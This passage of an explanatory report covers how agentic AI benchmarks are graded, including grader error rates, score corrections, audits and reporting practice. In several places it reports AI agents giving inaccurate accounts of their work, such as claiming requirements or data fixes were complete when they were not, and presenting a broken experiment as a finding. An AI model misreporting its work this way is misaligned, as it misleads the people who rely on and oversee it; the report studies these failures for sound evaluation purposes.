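All the earlier steps use solutions that the builder thought to include. To find other mistakes, people have to judge a random sample of real submissions, preferably without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample should include passes and failures from every agent in the comparison. Saving the random seed lets others draw the same sample. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* saved the seed for its human review of a fifth of its automated verdicts.

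For GameEngineBench, two experts reviewed 195 submissions, five from each of 39 randomly chosen tasks. Each expert reviewed about half, with 30 submissions reviewed by both. They initially agreed on 27 of those 30. They disagreed on the other three because the instructions were ambiguous or it was unclear how to interpret the game's behavior, but they reached agreement after discussion. The experts upheld all of the grader's verdicts.

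Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If n independent verdicts contain no mistakes, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 195 verdicts this gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent. But the five submissions for a task all face the same tests, so they aren't independent. If we count the 39 tasks instead, up to 7.4 percent of them could contain a faulty verdict of the kind the experts looked for. Ding and colleagues report a similar limit. The offline setting rejected none of the 59 accepted patches it could have affected, but the true rejection rate could be as high as 4.95 percent. Ruling out a rate of 3 percent would have taken 99 patches.

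### How grading errors change a ranking

Let p be the share of tasks an agent truly completes, r the share of its correct work that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong work that the grader accepts. The observed pass rate q has two parts, the correct work that passes and the wrong work that passes:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an agent completes 600 of 1,000 tasks, so its true success rate p is 0.60. The grader rejects 10% of correct results (r = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (a = 0.05). It passes 540 of the 600 correct results and 20 of the 400 wrong ones, so the measured success rate q is 0.56.

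A better agent completes 650 tasks, but the grader rejects its correct work more often, with r = 0.20. Perhaps it tends to use a library that the grading machine doesn't have. Now 520 correct results pass, along with an average of 17.5 wrong ones:

q = 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.5375

The better agent scores 2.25 points lower. It scores lower whenever the grader rejects more than about 16.5 percent of its correct work.

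The ranking goes wrong here because the error rates differ between the agents. If both had r = 0.10 and a = 0.05, the formula could be written as

q = a + p(1 − r − a)

and the better agent would keep its place, with a lead of 4.25 points instead of 5. Equal errors shrink the differences between agents but don't reverse them, as long as r and a add up to less than 1.

The two errors can also offset each other in the overall score. If we treat the average results for the tests that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Lu and colleagues as r = 0.24 and a = 0.26, an agent with p = 0.60 would score about 0.56. That is close to the truth, but over 18 percent of the agent's passes would be wrong, so a developer who used these tests to choose patches would get many bad ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, r is 0.50 and a is 0.11, and the same agent would score only about 0.35.

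### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true success rate:

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a)

The corrected values are 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60 for the first agent and 0.4875 / 0.75 = 0.65 for the second, which puts the agents in the right order. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

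The correction fails if the builder measures r and a on one agent and applies them to another. With the first agent's rates, the second agent's estimate would be 0.4875 / 0.85, or 0.57, and the second agent would still rank lower. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the rates assumes the judge makes the same errors on every model. Rates measured on mutants have the same problem, because agents' mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the mutants.

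Small samples also make the corrected success rate imprecise. If people review 20 correct solutions and find that the grader rejected two, the estimate of r is 0.10, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. With q = 0.56 and a = 0.05, the corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 54 to 81 percent. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions and reported a corrected difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

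The formula returns a negative success rate whenever the estimate of a is larger than q. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative. The result is also unstable when r and a add up to nearly 1. With r = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a one-point error in q moves the estimate of p by ten points.

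If people have reviewed a random sample of each agent's passes and failures, there is a simpler way. Let u be the share of passes they judge wrong and v the share of failures they judge correct. Then

p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)v

In the first example u is 20/560 and v is 60/440, which again gives 0.60. This avoids dividing by a small number, but u and v depend on how good the agent is, so each agent needs its own sample. It is also easy to confuse u with a. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 26.1 percent of passing SWE-Gym patches were wrong, which is a value of u.

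Neither formula repairs a single verdict, so neither helps a developer who trains a model on the verdicts.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Trial runs show how a grader behaves, but some faults are easier to find by asking about its design. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this in 2025. They drew on 17 benchmarks that AI companies used or that had won awards, on faults that others had reported, and on their own experience. It has three parts:

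| Part | Examples of what the builder checks |
|---|---|
| Task validity | Each run starts from a clean state; the agent can't reach the answers; an automatic solver can complete the task; strange results in trial runs have an explanation |
| Outcome validity | Listing every possible answer doesn't pass; someone has verified the tests; a state comparison covers every successful end state; repeated runs agree |
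| Reporting | The data and grader are public; the builder states known flaws and estimates their effect; scores come with statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines |

Zhu and colleagues applied their benchmark checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and WebArena. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design.

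In the assessment, each benchmark earned one point for every item it satisfied. The total is a poor measure of how wrong a benchmark's scores are, because one missing item can matter more than several others together. An agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer because of a single isolation failure, while WebArena's string-matching flaws added only a few percent. The assessment also describes the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and several have changed since.

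Its use on CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on websites, shows how the questions help find faults. When the researchers tried to show that the tasks could be completed, agents in trial runs passed one kind of attack suspiciously often for a hard benchmark. This led the researchers to the server that agents could contact directly. By checking whether the grader's target matched real success, they also found that the grader searched for a pause command that might never have run. The revision reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result.

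A grader that passes these checks can still go wrong later. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's measured success on that part of the benchmark by 28 points. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the task environment, the grader, the harness or the scoring rule changes. Much of the audit can be automated if the builder keeps the reference solutions, mutants and alternative solutions with their expected verdicts.

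### AI reviewers and engineers

Reading every task and its tests takes people a long time, so builders increasingly give part of the work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compared agent and human review in an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed every task.

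The agents' route found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. When the agents' route reported a kind of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74 percent of the time. The two differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents' route. An audit by agents alone could therefore miss many of the faults that let wrong work pass.

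The comparison covered only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so it doesn't show how many faults the filter missed. The engineers could also read the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have increased their agreement with it.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an auditor on Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of the tasks. People checked 56 of these findings and judged 73 percent fully correct and 91 percent at least partly correct. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read the records of agents' runs, 23 of 25 findings were fully correct.

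To see what such an auditor misses, Wang and colleagues ran it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently set out to repair. The auditor found 14 of them. On BixBench, a biology benchmark with 24 faults known from expert review, it found 15, while BenchGuard, the similar tool behind *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), found 13, also with Opus 4.6. AI auditors are evidently good at listing possible faults for people to check, but a task may still be broken even if they find nothing wrong with it.

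Judging a single submission can be harder than judging a task, because the reviewer has to notice what the agent left out. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Django in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. A function was supposed to reject any value other than True or False. The agent's patch looked right because it checked whether the value was in (True, False), but it still accepted the number 1, which Python treats as equal to True.

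One study tested six older or smaller models as reviewers on 122 runs by a GPT-5.4 agent. Given an organised summary of the patch and its possible omissions, GPT-4.1 caught 69 percent of the defective patches but also rejected 62 percent of the acceptable ones. Given the official test results, it classified all 122 correctly. But the correct labels came from those same tests, so this result mainly shows that the model could read a test report.

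Letting the reviewers' software write its own tests helped less. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82 percent were defective, but only 30 percent of those that passed one were acceptable. Current models would probably do better. Guo and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same patches.

An AI reviewer used to test the grader should not receive the grader's results, since it may repeat them. It should get the instructions and a copy of the workspace where it can run commands. If it disagrees with the grader, it should supply an input that an engineer can run to see the error. Engineers also need to review a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may have missed the same fault.

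## Reading and reporting the scores

Even an error-free grader produces only a list of verdicts, which someone has to combine into one number. That number may be the share of tasks, attempts or tests passed, or of rubric points earned, and people call all of these the "score".

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) gave seven models 100 change requests that engineers had written for open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 percent. The graders award partial credit, so this is an average mark, not the share of tasks it finished. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks on all five of its tries.

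The percentage also depends on which tasks the builder kept. Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which puts an agent through a simulated working day in a small organisation, kept only tasks that at least one of four trial models had failed. A score on such a set doesn't show what share of ordinary work an agent can complete, and the selection may put the trial models at a disadvantage.

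Scoring also requires a rule for handling crashed runs. If 50 of 500 runs crash and 360 of the other 450 pass, the score is 80 percent if the crashed runs are excluded and 72 percent if they count as failures.

### Tests passed and tasks completed

An agent usually passes a larger share of tests than of tasks, because completing a task means passing all its tests. With ten independent tests and a 95 percent chance of passing each, the chance of passing them all is

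0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In practice one bug often breaks several tests at once, which makes the gap smaller than this for the same number of tests.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives coding agents 101 assignments, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note, gathers the requirements from colleagues and records, resolves contradictions between them, and writes code that hidden tests check. The two best models passed about 63 percent of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7 assignments and GPT-6 Astra completed 8.

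Six requirements are enough to produce such a gap. An agent that meets each one independently with probability 0.63 meets all six only 6 percent of the time.

Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments. The agents had evidently built more of each assignment but still left something out of nearly all of them. Their own reports did not reliably show what was missing, since 31 percent of the requirements that agents reported as finished failed their tests.

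Pooling the tests from all tasks can distort the result further. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, reports fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests separately. In one experiment, the agent passed 81.5 percent of 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 98.6 percent of 18,051 pass-to-pass tests. The pooled pass rate would be 96.5 percent, but an agent that did nothing would have scored 87.7 percent, because the pass-to-pass tests already pass on the untouched code.

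A pooled figure also gives the most weight to the tasks with the most tests. The Opus model in *WideSWE* passed 74.3 percent of the fail-to-pass tests for bug fixes and 39.8 percent of those for new features. The pooled figure is 47.2 percent, because nearly four-fifths of the tests are for new features. Weighting the two kinds of work equally would give 57.1 percent.

### One try, any try and every try

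Agents often succeed on one try at a task and fail on the next. If p is the chance of success on one try, and tries are independent, the formulas in this table give the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds and the chance that all k succeed. The last two columns compare the results of the best agent on *CoworkerBench* with the formulas' predictions.

| Measure | Formula | p = 0.80, k = 4 | CoworkerBench, k = 3, measured | CoworkerBench, k = 3, predicted |
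|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | p | 80% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Success on at least one try | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.8% | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| Success on every try | pᵏ | 41% | 50.0% | 31.7% |

The right measure depends on who will check the work. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try four times and keep a version that passes, so success on at least one try is a reasonable measure. If an agent issues refunds unattended, nobody checks its work first, so the company needs to know how often the agent succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task.

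The measured values for CoworkerBench are closer together than the predicted ones because the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent succeeded in all three tries on half of the tasks and in none on 16 percent, so only about a third had mixed results. Nobody can calculate the second and third measures from the first, so anyone running a benchmark has to repeat the tasks and report the results.

Repeated tries also magnify grading errors. If the grader accepts 5 percent of wrong work at random, an agent that can't do a task has a 19 percent chance of passing at least once in four tries and a 40 percent chance in ten. False rejections lower the every-try measure instead. If the grader rejects 10 percent of correct work, a perfect agent passes all four tries only 66 percent of the time.

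### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work it represents, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For n tasks, each tried once, the 95 percent margin is roughly

1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 points on 500 tasks and 7.8 points on 100 tasks, so a two-point lead on either set could easily be luck.

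Extra tries narrow the margin less than extra tasks do, because tries at the same task tend to have the same result. If ρ is the correlation between two tries at a task, and the agent makes k tries at each, the margin becomes

1.96 √( p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk) )

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.71 between tries at the same task in four sets of software runs. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering judgment, used 60 tasks with three tries each. For a model scoring near 50 percent, the margin of error would be 7.3 points if the tries were unrelated and 12.7 points if they always agreed. With a correlation of 0.71 it would be 11.4 points, so the two extra tries per task would reduce the margin by only 1.3 points.

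Claude Fable 5.2 leads that benchmark with 52.2 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 46.1 percent, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be due to chance, even under the most cautious assumption.

Two agents that attempted the same tasks can be compared more precisely if their results for each task are public. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent completed and c the number that only the second completed. The difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

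1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose one agent completes 400 of 500 tasks and another completes 385. The first completes 25 tasks that the second fails, and the second completes 10 that the first fails. The first agent's lead is 3.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.3, so it is probably real. A reader who saw only the two percentages would have to treat them as separate samples, with a margin of 5.1 points, and could not tell whether the lead was real.

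These margins cover only chance variation in which tasks and tries were sampled. A grader that wrongly rejects a tenth of correct work will still do so with 50,000 tasks, and correcting the scores for this requires estimates of the grader's error rates.

### The harness, the time limit and the tools

The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Every run began with the same files, had a limit of 150 turns, and ended with the same checks on the final state. GLM-5.3 fully completed 13.5 percentage points more of the tasks in the OpenCode harness than in Codex.

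The average scores for those two configurations, which include partial credit, were 70.3 and 68.6, so the harnesses look about equal on averages alone. Across all the general tasks, 50.8 percent of runs scored at least 0.80, but only 26.2 percent got full credit. Many runs fell just short of full credit, and a small difference between harnesses can decide whether a run like that counts as complete.

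Chance probably widened the 13.5-point gap, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task and the gap is between the best and worst of seven harnesses. It is still well beyond the margin of about 7 points for two separate samples of that size. *Continue or Restart?* has firmer evidence from 7,102 software tasks. Qwen3.5 solved 47.3 percent of them in the SWE-agent harness and 33.2 percent in OpenHands, a difference of 14.1 points with a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 16.

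Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the model affects scores much more than the harness does. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in its developer's own harness and in a shared one. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the strongest and weakest models were 45 points apart, and the best and worst harnesses were 9 points apart.

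This is consistent with the other results. The eight models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of model could make a large difference to the scores. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so an effect of 9 points could easily reverse their order.

A time limit can change a ranking too. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gives agents up to eight hours per task to find bugs in interactive software. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0 percent of the tasks and took 12 minutes on average, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5 percent and took 102 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably lower Qwen's score and leave Grok's about the same.

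Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, but it fully completed fewer Harness-Bench tasks there.

The available tools can change what a task measures. In SWE-CoWork, much of the work is asking colleagues the right questions. In sudo L7, agents have no web access and nobody answers questions during a run, so an agent that needs clarification can only ask for it in its final report, which ends the attempt.

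To compare two models, an examiner has to use the same tasks, grader, harness, tools, limits and number of tries for both. Running each model in its developer's own harness compares two products instead. A buyer may want that comparison, but the result shouldn't be credited to the model alone.

### Work that passes and is still unwanted

An agent could repair report.py with 300 lines of tangled code, leave six scratch files beside it, and still get full marks from the sales-report grader. Tests of behaviour rarely cover whether the code is readable, whether the change stayed within the request, or whether the request was sensible.

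Heiner and colleagues give an example from an app for charitable donations. A user asked Claude Opus 5.5 to let people split a donation across several organisations. Opus built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests. But the app could already do this, and Opus had come across the relevant code. The app now had two systems for one feature. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing one and asked what was missing.

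Other harm comes from side effects outside the code. In another of their tasks, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. Deploying the one-line edit could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. An agent that makes the edit without warning the user follows the instruction but leaves the user exposed to that risk.

Benchmark builders can test for some of this. According to Heiner and colleagues, the benchmark FrontierCode assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's patch. Maintainers write its criteria, which cover correctness, tests, scope, style and code quality. A patch that misses a blocking criterion scores zero. Pigott likewise has must-pass checks for faults that would make a maintainer refuse a change. A script can check that only permitted files changed, but it can't really judge whether a function is easy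 to follow.

If a builder measures such qualities, separate scores are more useful than a blend. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), which tests teams of coding agents, has one score for passing the official tests and another for completing the team's workflow without breaking its rules. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the tests in 20.8 percent of runs and completed the workflow in 47.2 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the tests less often, in 13.6 percent, but completed the workflow about as often, in 53.2 percent. The two models' average scores would be nearly identical.

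### Giving the test results to a model grader

sudo L7 uses tests in a different way. Staff-level engineers, who are senior enough to decide what should be built, wrote its 60 tasks. Each comes with a list of criteria that the agent never sees, 1,287 in all. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the run, inspects and runs the code, and gives a verdict on each criterion. In 44 tasks it also receives the output of tests or other scripted checks. It treats this as evidence, so a passing test never earns a mark by itself and a failing one never costs a mark by itself.

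An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion that the task's author placed in the two most serious categories. Of these 374 criteria, 54 percent concern something other than working code, such as raising a risk or reporting honestly what the agent had checked. In one task, Opus 5.5 repaired more of a faulty dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it said it had fixed the labels while known problems remained.

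An executable grader would have missed that, but the model grader may make too many mistakes of its own. Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate graders with a software engineer on 293 verdicts. Each grader agreed with the engineer on 85 or 86 percent of them, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85 percent.

There is only thin evidence that the models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The verdicts come from only five tasks, and the 95 percent intervals run from about 78 to 93 percent. When the three models were unanimous, the engineers saw the verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. GPT-6 Sol, the grader that produces the published scores, was not one of the three.

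The strict pass rule also compounds grading errors. Each task has about six decisive criteria. If 15 percent of verdicts were wrong at random, an attempt that met all six would pass only 0.85⁶ = 38 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 percent of its attempts, which suggests that the real errors are fewer or occur together on a few ambiguous criteria. When two engineers disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, since some criteria may have no clear answer.

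A model grader may also be least reliable on the questions that tests can't settle. In *CoworkerBench*, human reviewers agreed with the model judge 93.6 percent of the time on most checks, but only 81.7 percent of the time on checks about keeping information confidential. When the judge was wrong, it was too lenient, so the published pass rates may be too high.

Test results and narrow questions should both help the judge, but its final verdict is still subjective. Anyone relying on sudo L7 scores should treat scores a few points apart as equal.

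### Work that people graded

Epoch AI had people grade models on its own work. The tasks in the October round, summarised in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Hong and colleagues stress that this score still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every result.

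GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what the models could do. This failure would have been hard to catch with a script, because a check that the experiment ran and the report existed would have passed.

In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to leave this kind of grading to them.

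The 17 points are only a rough estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The result also may not carry over to software repair, because Epoch's work is research and communication. Still, it shows that equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal usefulness.

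### In defence of tests

Hand grading on this scale is practical for a few dozen pieces of work. Running tests on a saved workspace takes very little work, so a benchmark can include hundreds of tasks and several tries at each, which is the only way to get narrow margins of error. Tests can also be very consistent, as La and colleagues found when they regraded their game-engine submissions.

When a test is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line, fix it, and regrade every saved run. A judge's mistaken verdict is harder to fix, since correcting it doesn't stop the judge from making the same mistake on the next run.

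Rankings can also stay the same when many tasks are flawed, provided the flaws affect all agents about equally. Shi and colleagues found that three representative tasks from a benchmark ranked 16 configurations in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was lower where tasks varied more, at 0.75 for the security benchmark CyberGym. If so few tasks can determine the order, many of the others could be faulty without changing it.

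The percentage is less reliable. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then judged about 30 percent of those tasks to be broken. An agent that passed only the sound tasks, and all of them, would have scored about 70 percent, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

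Faulty tasks also tend to be among the ones that agents fail. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and about a third of those tasks were broken. As scores approach the maximum, a growing share of the remaining failures comes from faults in the benchmark.

Outsiders can find such faults only if they can see the tests. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted. A score like that lacks one of the main advantages of executable grading, which is that outsiders can inspect the tests.

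For most purposes, the best approach is to report the test results as the main score and have people review a random sample of the passing work for everything the tests don't cover.

### What to report

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with the results of audits, requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Together with the points above, a report of scores should contain:

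- What the percentage counts, including how it treats partial credit and crashed runs.
- The number of tasks and of tries at each, with success on one try and on every try.
- A 95 percent interval that allows for tries at the same task having similar results.
- The result for each task, so that others can make paired comparisons.
- The model version and reasoning setting, the harness and its version, the tools and network access, the limits on time and steps, and the cost.
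- The version of the tasks and grader, and how the builder selected the tasks.
- Ganhotra's audit trail.
- The name of any model judge, how often it agrees with people, and which part of the score depends on it.
- Which qualities of the work nobody graded.
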